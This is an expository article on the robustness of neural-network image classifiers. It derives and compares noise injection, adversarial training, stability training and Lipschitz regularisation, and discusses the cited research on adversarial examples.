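# Smoothing a neural network between its training points: noise injection, adversarial training and Lipschitz regularisation compared

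## What training on data points fixes and what it leaves open

A neural-network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The network's weights determine this function. They start at random values, and training adjusts them using a finite set of labelled examples. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label for each example, and gradient descent changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss.

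The loss depends only on the network's output at the training examples. The trained network still gives an answer for every possible input, and away from the examples, a change too small for a person to see can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Three common methods try to smooth the function around and between the training points. Noise injection adds fresh random noise, usually Gaussian, to the inputs during training. Adversarial training searches near each example for the input with the highest loss and trains on that input. Lipschitz regularisation adds a penalty on how fast the output changes with the input.

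### Measuring a perturbation and its effect

The decision surface is the network's output as a function of its input. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. An image's distance from the boundary depends on the distance measure, and the literature uses several.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, here taken to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a list of changes to those numbers. Its L∞ norm is the largest single change, and its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019) uses a third measure, the root-mean-squared error (RMSE), which is the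 L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. For CIFAR-10 that square root is about 55.4, so an RMSE of 0.01 is an L2 norm of about 0.55. Changing every value by 0.01 gives this L2 norm, and so does changing a single value by 0.55, but the L∞ norm is 0.01 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. The symbol ε is the size of the largest perturbation an attacker may use, measured in the stated norm.

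The input gradient is the derivative of a single number, either the loss or one of the scores, with respect to every element of the input. It points in the direction in which that number rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. Stacking the gradients of all the scores gives the Jacobian, which for a CIFAR-10 image has 10 rows and 3,072 columns.

Gradient and Jacobian describe the surface at one point. The Lipschitz constant covers a region. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

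$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs in the region. If the region is the whole input space the constant is global, and if it is a small ball around one input the constant is local. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, set out two facts that much of the later work uses. A differentiable function with a single output has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ exactly when its gradient is nowhere longer than $L$. And when one function feeds into another, the product of their constants is a valid bound for the pair, so a network's bound is the product over its layers. Depth therefore matters a good deal: four layers with a constant of 2 each allow a total of 16, and eight such layers allow 256.

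The connection to classification runs through the margin, the gap δ between the highest and the second-highest score. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) gives the condition as

$$\varepsilon L < \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $L$ is the local constant on the ball of radius ε around the input. If it holds, no perturbation up to size ε changes the class. With a margin of 2 and a local constant of 4, an L2 perturbation below about 0.35 is harmless. The quantity that counts is thus the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger and leaves the decision boundary where it was.

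Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at ε is, ideally, the share for which it gives the correct answer at every point within distance ε. Nobody can check every point in 3,072 dimensions, so in practice researchers run a stated attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack can therefore overstate robustness. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) give an example in which a common attack, limited to a distance of 0.5 from an image, returned an adversarial example at 0.494, while their own search found the boundary at 0.178. Certified accuracy counts only inputs for which there is a guarantee, so it doesn't depend on the choice of attack, but it is usually lower. Woods and colleagues summarise the curve of accuracy against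 perturbation size as a single number, the accuracy-robustness area (ARA), which is the area between that curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier.

### Many functions through the same points

Suppose the input is a single number and there are two training examples, $x = 0$ with label −1 and $x = 1$ with label +1. The sign of the output is the predicted class. The straight line $f(x) = 2x - 1$ fits both points, has its decision boundary halfway between them, and has Lipschitz constant 2. Now consider

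$$g(x) = 2x - 1 + 2\sin(100\pi x).$$

The sine term is zero at both training points, so $g$ matches $f$ there and has the same training loss for any loss function. But $g(0.005)$ is about +1, so moving 0.005 away from the first example flips its class. The Lipschitz constant of $g$ is about 630. Other amplitudes and frequencies give infinitely many more functions with the same training loss.

Even if training also fixed the slope at each training point, the function could still change sharply nearby. For example, $-\cos(\pi x) + 2\sin^2(50\pi x)$ passes through both points with a slope of zero but changes sign within 0.01 of $x = 0$. Woods and colleagues raise the same problem for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The gradient can be zero at every training point even when there is a "cliff" in the loss arbitrarily close by.

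The example also shows that average and worst-case behaviour can differ. If we replace the sine with a single spike, 0.001 wide and centred on $x = 0.005$, the answer is wrong only inside the spike. Noise drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 lands there about once in 200 draws, so the average behaviour near $x = 0$ is excellent. The worst-case behaviour is as bad as before, because an attacker who can search will find the spike. In one dimension 200 draws take little compute, but with 3,072 input dimensions a bad region can occupy a far smaller share of the neighbourhood.

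Woods and colleagues call the training problem "underconstrained" and illustrate it in four panels. In the first, training specifies the surface at the data points and leaves it free to take any shape elsewhere. The second adds noise, which somewhat improves the behaviour between the points but is statistically unlikely to improve the worst of it. The third shows adversarial training, which targets the worst points directly and gives a smoother surface. The fourth adds a stochastic Lipschitz penalty, which makes the surface smoother still. For each training image, the procedure draws a few of the network's outputs at random and penalises their derivatives with respect to the input, which takes less computation than using the whole Jacobian.

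The picture is a schematic, and its ranking could be wrong for several reasons. Whether noise leaves the worst case nearly unchanged presumably depends on the amount of noise and the number of dimensions. The penalty might add little to adversarial training. A smoother surface might also fit the data less well, which the picture doesn't show because it covers only the surface's shape.

### Why training does not choose a smooth function by itself

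The argument so far shows only that a network can represent jagged functions, but it can represent smooth ones too. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any function, including one that is constant around each training point, which a purely linear classifier cannot do. The evidence mostly suggests that gradient descent, left alone, does not end up near such a function.

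The first systematic demonstration came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make the network assign it to a chosen wrong class, while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. They tested networks for MNIST (handwritten digits of 784 pixels), AlexNet, then the leading network for the ImageNet photographs, and QuocNet, a very large network trained on YouTube frames. They found a change that worked for every sample they tested. For AlexNet, the average root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.0065.

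"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compares adversarial distortions with random noise and provides the clearest early measurement of the gap between average and worst case. For one small MNIST network, adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 were enough to reduce accuracy on the training set to zero. Larger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors on the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Even at a standard deviation of 1, where the digits are hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly. The same experiments give an early hint that making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy. Among linear classifiers, heavier weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the distortion needed from 0.062 to 0.14, but test error also rose from 7.4% to 20%.

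Szegedy and colleagues also calculated a limit on how steep AlexNet could be. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of a layer is at most the operator norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Their bounds for the eight weighted layers range from 2.75 to 11, and the product is roughly 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation layers. The network would reach this upper bound only if every layer stretched the same perturbation by its maximum. Szegedy and colleagues emphasise that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist. The evidence that they do comes from the attacks.

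*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) computed local Lipschitz constants for AlexNet at individual samples and found that the largest was about three orders of magnitude above the constant estimated empirically. Perturbations along the steepest direction attained this steepness and fooled the network more easily than perturbations in most other directions, but the steepness fell off quickly outside a small neighbourhood of each sample.

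The Lipschitz constant can also become large just because the scores grow. With the usual losses, once every training example is on the correct side, scaling up the output lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing. In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, Luo (2025) derives that the Lipschitz bound grows without limit near convergence. Some of that growth is the harmless rescaling described above, so a raw Lipschitz constant can overstate a network's fragility.

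#### The local-linearity explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the input space, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for nearly the opposite: the networks are fragile because they are too close to linear. Take a linear score $w^\top x$ and allow each input element to change by at most ε. The most damaging choice changes every element by ε with the sign of the corresponding weight, and the score then moves by

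$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is the number of elements and $m$ the average size of a weight. The L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however large $n$ is, while the effect grows with $n$. With 3,072 elements and an average weight of 0.1, a change of 1/255 in each, one step of an 8-bit image, shifts the score by about 1.2.

If a deep network is roughly linear near an image, the same recipe should work with the input gradient in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient computation:

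$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

with $J$ the loss, θ the weights and $y$ the correct label. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network (a type built from piecewise-linear units), which gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1 the error rate of a convolutional version was 87.15%. Moving along the FGSM direction from an example image, they found that the wrong answers filled one broad stretch, which does not fit the idea of isolated pockets.

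The explanation assumes that the weights don't shrink as the number of inputs grows, since the sum would otherwise stay small, and that the network is close to linear over the whole distance ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the second assumption directly by computing exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line. The original image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different pieces, and there were significantly more transitions in the FGSM direction than in a random one, which the paper takes to falsify the linear explanation. That conclusion is perhaps too strong, because a surface made of many small pieces can still keep roughly the same slope from one to the next, and FGSM would then work for about the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave. The result does exclude the literal version of the explanation, in which the original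 image and its FGSM counterpart share a single linear piece.

Measurements by Yousefzadeh and O'Leary show how much the curvature matters in practice. They located exact points on the decision boundary of a 12-layer network that separates ships from planes in CIFAR-10. (The network is a small and slightly unusual case, with a smooth activation function, 200 wavelet coefficients in place of pixels, and 84% clean accuracy.) They compared the true distance to the boundary with a linear estimate, which assumes that the slope at the image stays constant. The estimate was too small, by a factor of about 2 for images very near the boundary and by 20 or more for some others. The surface is steeper at the image than on the way to the boundary, which agrees with the AlexNet measurements. The gradient was still a useful guide for search, since following its direction until the class changed gave a distance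 that was on average only 1.06 times the shortest one found.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also examined the straight lines between images. Most were simple, crossing a decision boundary only once when the two images belonged to different classes, and 89% of the lines between correctly classified ships stayed within the ship region. At least for this network, then, the irregular behaviour occurs in directions that lead away from a training image without leading towards another one.

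#### Proofs that training can pass over a robust network

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that, for a restricted class of problems, gradient descent converges to fragile functions even when robust ones are available, which the discussion so far has not shown. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units. The $m$ training inputs lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input elements, and are nearly orthogonal to one another. Each of the two classes makes up at least a fixed share of the inputs. Training uses the logistic or the exponential loss and follows gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, until the loss approaches zero.

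A robust network exists under even weaker conditions. It can be built by giving each training input its own hidden unit, with weights that point towards that input and a negative bias that keeps the unit switched off at all the others. If no two inputs have an inner product above $c \cdot d$ in absolute value, flipping the class of any example takes an L2 perturbation larger than $\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt{d}$. No network can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the inputs are only of order $\sqrt{d}$ apart.

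Earlier theorems show that gradient flow instead converges in direction to a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues prove that every such stationary point is fragile, because a single vector, a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$ with length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, flips every positive example when subtracted and every negative example when added.

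Unlike in a linear classifier, the smallest weights in these networks need not go with the widest gap between the classes, as a calculation with exactly orthogonal inputs shows. Take $d = 3{,}072$ and $m = 1{,}000$ (the theorem allows up to 1,024 here), with half the examples in each class. A network with only two hidden units, one along the sum of the positive inputs and one along the sum of the negative ones, gives every example a score of exactly 1 on the correct side, and half the sum of its squared weights is about 0.8. For the robust construction with 1,000 separate units, that figure is about 1,000. But the two-unit network's decision boundary is at an L2 distance of $\sqrt{d/m}$, or about 1.75, from each example, while the 1,000-unit network withstands perturbations of up to about 13.8. Each unit of the smaller network pools 500 inputs, so it needs little weight, but an attacker can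 exploit this pooling by moving slightly against all 500 at once.

The theorem holds for any width and any initialisation, provided that the loss goes to zero. It also explains why one perturbation often works on many images and often carries over to other networks trained on the same data, both of which experimenters had already observed. Its main restriction is that the dataset can have at most order $d$ examples, even when the inputs are orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues relax this to a limit on the number of examples exactly at the margin, and report experiments in which the same perturbation flips the predictions for almost all of a much larger dataset. Near-orthogonality is harder to defend for photographs, because raw pixel values are never negative and so two images usually have a large inner product.

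Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, reach a similar conclusion by analysing gradient descent over finite time. Their data come in $k$ clusters with exactly orthogonal centres and Gaussian noise around each centre, divided into two nearly balanced classes. They fix the second layer of the network, start the first from small random weights, and train with the logistic loss. Each hidden unit ends up close to an average of the cluster centres of its class, and perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can change the network's prediction, although robustness to perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$ was possible. This confirms, in their setting, a conjecture by Min and Vidal. When the labels identify the individual cluster and not only the class, the same kind of training yields a network of optimal robustness. This bears on the underdetermination argument because it suggests that the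 fragility in this setting was partly due to how little the labels specified.

There is some evidence that ordinary training itself encourages smoothness. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, finds that the finite steps of gradient descent, which gradient flow leaves out, can act as an implicit regulariser for smoothness. However, the attacks on ordinarily trained networks suggest that this effect is much too weak to provide worst-case robustness.

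### A decision surface one can plot

Rosca and colleagues test smoothness constraints on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. The inputs have only two dimensions, so they can draw the network's whole surface and see what each constraint does to it. They compare a plain four-layer network with networks smoothed in two ways. A gradient penalty adds a term to the loss that controls the length of the input gradient at and around the training data. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest stretching factor, so every layer, and hence the whole network, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 everywhere.

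The network with the gradient penalty still separates the crescents. The spectrally normalised network fits them poorly, with accuracy well below the baseline. Raising the permitted Lipschitz constant from 1 to 10 gives a much better fit, and so does keeping it at 1 and rescaling the data. Rescaling changes only the problem's units, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 can only be interpreted relative to the distance between the classes.

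Rosca and colleagues then measured the local Lipschitz constant in small neighbourhoods over the whole plane. The gradient penalty acted most strongly around the training data and left the individual layers fairly unconstrained. Spectral normalisation flattened the surface everywhere, including regions with no data, where smoothness uses capacity for little gain. They obtained these values by exhaustive grid search, which is feasible only because the plane has so few dimensions. A grid with 100 values per axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and $10^{6144}$ for a CIFAR-10 image. For images, researchers have to infer the shape of the surface from attacks, which can miss the worst point, and from bounds, which can greatly overestimate the surface's steepness.

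## Theory of noise injection: an average over directions

Noise injection gives the network labelled inputs from the space between its training examples, because each noisy copy keeps the label of the original. If ξ is the Gaussian noise vector, with standard deviation σ in every input element, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\xi),\,y)\big],$$

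where θ stands for the weights and ℓ for the loss.

### From noise to a penalty on the slope

Hold the weights and the label fixed and write $\ell(x)$ for the loss as a function of the input. For small noise,

$$\ell(x+\xi)\approx \ell(x)+\xi^\top\nabla\ell(x)+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top H(x)\,\xi,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Now average over the noise. The linear term vanishes because ξ and −ξ are equally likely. In the quadratic term, products of two different noise elements average to zero and squares average to σ², so only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

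$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\ell(x+\xi)\approx \ell(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H(x).$$

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the number of input elements $d$ times the average curvature over all directions.

For the squared error $\frac12\sum_k (f_k-t_k)^2$, with $t_k$ the target for output $k$, the trace has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,H=\|J\|_F^2+\sum_k (f_k-t_k)\,\Delta f_k.$$

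Here $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries of the Jacobian, and $\Delta f_k$ is the sum of the second derivatives of output $k$. The second part can be negative without limit, which makes the whole expression unusable as a penalty. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it can be dropped. (His printed formula has an extra factor of ½ in this part, which doesn't affect the argument.) Without noise, the best possible output for an input is the average target for that input. Small noise shifts this optimum by an amount of order σ². At the optimum the second part is therefore itself of order σ², and since it enters the objective multiplied by σ², its contribution is of order σ⁴. The individual errors need not be small, only their average for a given input. To order σ², training with noise then has the same minimum as training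 without noise on the loss plus

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\|_F^2.$$

Penalties on squared derivatives are called Tikhonov regularisers. One can also add this penalty directly to the loss, and Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, argued that explicit regularisation should be the method of choice in most practical applications.

For a network with a single output, $\|J\|_F$ is the slope in the steepest direction, so the penalty does include the worst direction, but with a small weight. A noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$ and typically changes the output by about $\sigma\|\nabla f\|$, whereas a step of the same length along the gradient would change it by $\sigma\sqrt d\,\|\nabla f\|$. With σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, noise of length 5.5 therefore penalises the slope only as much as a step of 0.1 along the gradient would.

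Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For two classes, Bishop's version of the penalty works out to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla a\|^2,$$

where $a$ is the score and $p$ the probability computed from it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.001 when it is 99.9% confident. On examples that the network already classifies with confidence, small noise thus puts very little pressure on the slope.

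### Where the approximation fails

The derivation needs a large dataset, a flexible network and noise that is small compared with the distance over which the function's slope changes. Two of the one-dimensional functions from the previous section show what happens otherwise. Both pass through the training points $x=0$ (target −1) and $x=1$ (target +1). We consider the squared error at $x=0$ with σ = 0.1.

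The function $2x-1+2\sin(100\pi x)$ has a slope of about 630 at the training points, so the formula predicts that noise will raise the loss by about 2,000. The true increase is about 1, because the sine never exceeds 1 however steep it is. The function $-\cos(\pi x)+2\sin^2(50\pi x)$ has a slope of zero at the same points, so the formula predicts no increase. The true increase is about 0.8, more than the loss of 0.5 from always predicting zero. For both functions the approximation is good only when σ is well below 0.003. The second case favours noise because noise of moderate size, unlike a penalty on the derivative at a training point, penalises a steep change close to that point.

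ReLU networks bend only at the borders between their linear pieces, so an expansion at one point misses any borders that the noise crosses. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, assume an infinitely differentiable loss in their derivation, then measure how much the expansion leaves out. They used six-layer networks with 256 units per layer and added noise at every layer except the output. At initialisation, the slope penalty was larger than the remainder for every noise variance they tried, from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. Networks trained with the penalty also had similar test losses throughout training to networks trained with actual noise. These results are reasonable evidence that the formula describes average behaviour, at least early in training, but the experiments did not examine worst-case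 perturbations.

For squared error there is also an exact answer that doesn't depend on small noise. The best output for any input is the average target for that input, and this holds for noisy inputs too. With the two training points above, the minimiser is

$$f^*(x)=\tanh\!\left(\frac{2x-1}{4\sigma^2}\right),$$

whose decision boundary lies exactly halfway between the points for every σ. The infinitely many functions that tied under the ordinary loss no longer do, because Gaussian noise reaches every point on the line with some probability. In principle, then, noise removes the underdetermination completely, but actual training uses only a finite number of noise vectors.

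### Why noise rarely meets the worst direction

Take a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and the score $w^\top x+b$, where the weight vector $w$ has length 1. Let $x$ be a correctly classified image at an L2 distance of 0.5 from the decision boundary.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to every element of the input. The noise vector has a length of about $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.5$, eleven times the distance of 0.5 to the boundary. But only the component of the noise along $w$ can change the class, and that component is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The class flips only if this component reaches 0.5 towards the boundary, which is five standard deviations and has a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

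An attacker who knows $w$ can reach the boundary by subtracting $0.5\,w$. This perturbation has a length of 0.5 and an RMSE of 0.5/55.4, or about 0.009. If all the weights are equal in size, every colour value changes by a little over two steps of an 8-bit image.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200 passes through the data use 10 million noisy copies. If every image were at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary, about three copies would fall on the wrong side, and the noisy training loss would do little to move the boundary further away. The length of the noise vectors is also nearly constant, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 around 5.5. Practically none of the copies would lie within a distance of 5 of their original image, so training would never test the network at the distances an attacker uses. The network's behaviour there depends on how it interpolates between the clean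 image and a distant shell of noisy copies.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned this geometry into a general result. Let $r^*$ be the distance from an image to the nearest point of the decision boundary. Choose $m$ random directions and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the class using only combinations of those directions. For a linear classifier its length is about

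$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r^*.$$

This is because projecting any fixed vector, including the one that points to the boundary, onto a random $m$-dimensional subspace keeps on average a fraction $m/d$ of its squared length. With $m=d$, the search is unrestricted and finds the adversarial perturbation. With $m=1$, the search is limited to a single random direction, and the distance to the boundary grows by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 400 for the ImageNet networks tested.

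An attacker who can search even a few directions does much better than random noise. In the linear example, an attacker limited to combinations of 25 random directions can reach the boundary with a perturbation of the same length as the noise, 5.5, since $5.5\times\sqrt{25/3072}\approx 0.5$. Fawzi and colleagues call such perturbations semi-random and conclude that classifiers remain vulnerable even when noise is "overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial".

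For nonlinear classifiers, the result requires a nearly flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. Their theorem requires the distance $r^*$ to the boundary, divided by the radius of that ball, to be below about $0.2\,m/d$, up to a constant. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the radius would have to be more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. They did not verify this condition directly, but they tested the prediction on 1,000 images for each of four networks, two small ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, for subspaces from the whole space down to a hundredth of the dimensions. A hundredth is still about 1,500 dimensions for an ImageNet network, so the support for single random directions is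 less direct and comes mainly from plots of two-dimensional slices, in which the boundary is almost straight except where several classes meet.

The factor also depends on the kind of noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ. If Σ is scaled so that the variances add up to 1, the ratio between random and worst-case robustness is of order $\|w\|/\|\sqrt\Sigma\,w\|$. Noise that is equally strong in all directions gives $\sqrt d$ again. If all the variance lay along $w$, the ratio would be of order 1. Noise injection is therefore weak because it spreads the noise over every direction. Concentrating the noise would require knowing the harmful direction for each image, which adversarial training finds by searching.

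### The case for noise: errors under noise imply nearby errors

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use the same geometry to argue for a much closer connection between the two kinds of robustness. If a linear classifier makes errors on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the image to the nearest error is

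$$r^*=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The dimension does not appear. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23, although a typical noisy copy is at 5.5. On this view, adversarial examples are no surprise for a network that makes even rare mistakes under noise, and lowering the error rate under noise has to push the boundary away.

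Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of the noisy copies were misclassified. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient while staying within the allowed distance. Most images lay close to the line for a linear model, whether the network was trained ordinarily or with noise. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than its behaviour under noise would predict. On average, noise training and adversarial training each increased both the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had the larger effect on the noise level and adversarial training on the distance.

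They also give a theorem that holds for an error region of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ < ½ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A high error rate under noise therefore proves that noisy copies have errors close by, but the clean image could still be far from every error. The inequality also gives only an upper limit on the distance, so a low error rate does not rule out a narrow spike of errors next to the clean image.

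Both kinds of departure from the linear picture seem to occur. Ford and colleagues report that an adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small perturbations but no more robust to noise, which they attribute to a violation of the linearity assumption. The frequency of one error under noise is also evidently a poor guide to how close a different error may be. In an ImageNet example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph at σ = 0.08 were classified as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the linear model predicts a distance of 0.246 to the poodle class. An attack aimed at that class succeeded at 0.189, but an attack aimed at any wrong class succeeded at 0.024.

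If the linear relation holds roughly, noise training should help, but it requires a lot of noise. Keeping the nearest error at a distance of 0.5 requires σ ≈ 0.21 if the error rate on the noisy copies is 1%, or σ = 0.15 if it is about 1 in 2,300. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15 that reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Its average test error rate of 22.5% is hundreds of times too high for a distance of 0.5, though this compares only orders of magnitude because error rates differ between images. The network needs a low error rate on noisy copies of new images as well as training images.

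The benefit can also be specific to the noise used in training. Training an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise raised its average accuracy on a benchmark of common image corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6%, but lowered its accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on altered contrast. The network classified 57% of images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise, but only 10% when the noisy images had been saved as JPEG files, a change that a person can hardly see.

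*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) provides better evidence for noise. It uses a synthetic but highly nonlinear visual task whose true decision boundary is known. With training that approximated unlimited data, ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attack to images that the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors were mostly close to the true boundary, where people also find the images difficult. Together with the gap between noisy training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10, these results suggest that noise training is weak on photographs partly because there is too little data.

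### Noise inside the network

Noise can also enter at the hidden layers. Camuto and colleagues show that the small-noise penalty for squared error then becomes a sum over layers,

$$\frac12\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\|J_k(x)\|_F^2,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, σₖ is the noise level at layer $k$, and $J_k$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the values at that layer. The term for $k=0$ is Bishop's. The other terms limit the sensitivity of the later layers only, and since all the noise passes through the last layers, these receive the most regularisation. Noise in a late layer therefore does not by itself prevent an early layer from magnifying a small change in the input.

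Liu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, place a noise layer before every convolution and keep the noise on after training. To classify an image, they run the network several times with fresh noise and average the class probabilities; the benefit levels off at about ten runs. Adding noise only at test time reduced accuracy to about 20% even without an attack, so the network must be trained with noise too. Training minimises the average loss of the noisy networks, which by Jensen's inequality is an upper bound on the loss of their averaged prediction.

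Liu and colleagues also claim that training with noise layers is equivalent to adding a penalty on the Lipschitz constant of the loss. They start from the expansion with $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}\,H$, assume that the loss is a convex function of the noise, and replace the trace with the Lipschitz constant. That last step does not follow, because the Hessian measures how fast the slope changes, while the Lipschitz constant limits the slope itself. For example, the function $10x$ is convex and has a Hessian of zero, but its Lipschitz constant is 10. The convexity assumption is also doubtful, since the loss of a deep network is not generally convex in its input. Bishop's argument gives a sounder but more limited link, because $\|J\|_F$ is never smaller than the steepest slope of the network's output at a point. Small noise therefore penalises an upper bound on the local slope, on average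 over the training points, but does not limit the slope elsewhere.

The noise at test time may also contribute to the reported robustness of these networks, because it disturbs the gradients that an attacker computes. Liu and colleagues give this as one purpose of the noise, although their attack does account for the randomisation.

### Stability training

A practical problem with noise injection is that the network has to classify heavily degraded images correctly, and this can take capacity away from the original task. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, observed the effect on an image-ranking task, where the score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and 5,065 at σ = 0.2. Their alternative computes the ordinary loss on the clean image only and adds a term that compares the outputs for the clean image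 and a noisy copy:

$$L=L_0(x)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x),\,f(x+\xi)\big).$$

The number α sets the strength of the added term, and $D$ is a measure of distance between outputs. Zheng and colleagues describe the aim as flattening the function around each image and do not derive a Lipschitz penalty, but for small noise the connection is short. If $D$ is the squared L2 distance, its average over the noise is

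$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\|f(x+\xi)-f(x)\|^2\approx\sigma^2\|J(x)\|_F^2.$$

This is the Jacobian penalty again, but unlike Bishop's result, it does not depend on a good fit, because the label does not appear in the term. For classification, the term is the cross-entropy between the two predicted distributions, which also rewards confident predictions on the clean image. The term still averages over random directions, so the step along the worst direction has the same small weight as before.

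Zheng and colleagues intended the method for everyday distortions such as JPEG compression, resizing and cropping. To save computation, they trained on the original task first and then fine-tuned only the final fully connected layers with the stability term, so the earlier layers remained as sensitive as before. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compared the method with ordinary data augmentation on ImageNet, using distortions that included adversarial examples. Stability training did as well or better on specific transformations, was more robust to distortion types and strengths absent from training, and had fewer side effects.

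Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, are more sceptical that training with noise alone protects against worst-case perturbations. They note that an earlier defence of this kind turned out to be ineffective. Ford and colleagues, by contrast, measured a moderate improvement. Li, Chen and colleagues keep the stability term but also add noise at test time and take a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image, a method known as randomized smoothing. The result of the vote is guaranteed not to change under any perturbation below a calculated L2 size, which is larger when the network's answers are more consistent under noise. This guarantee does not apply when the same network is run once on a clean image.

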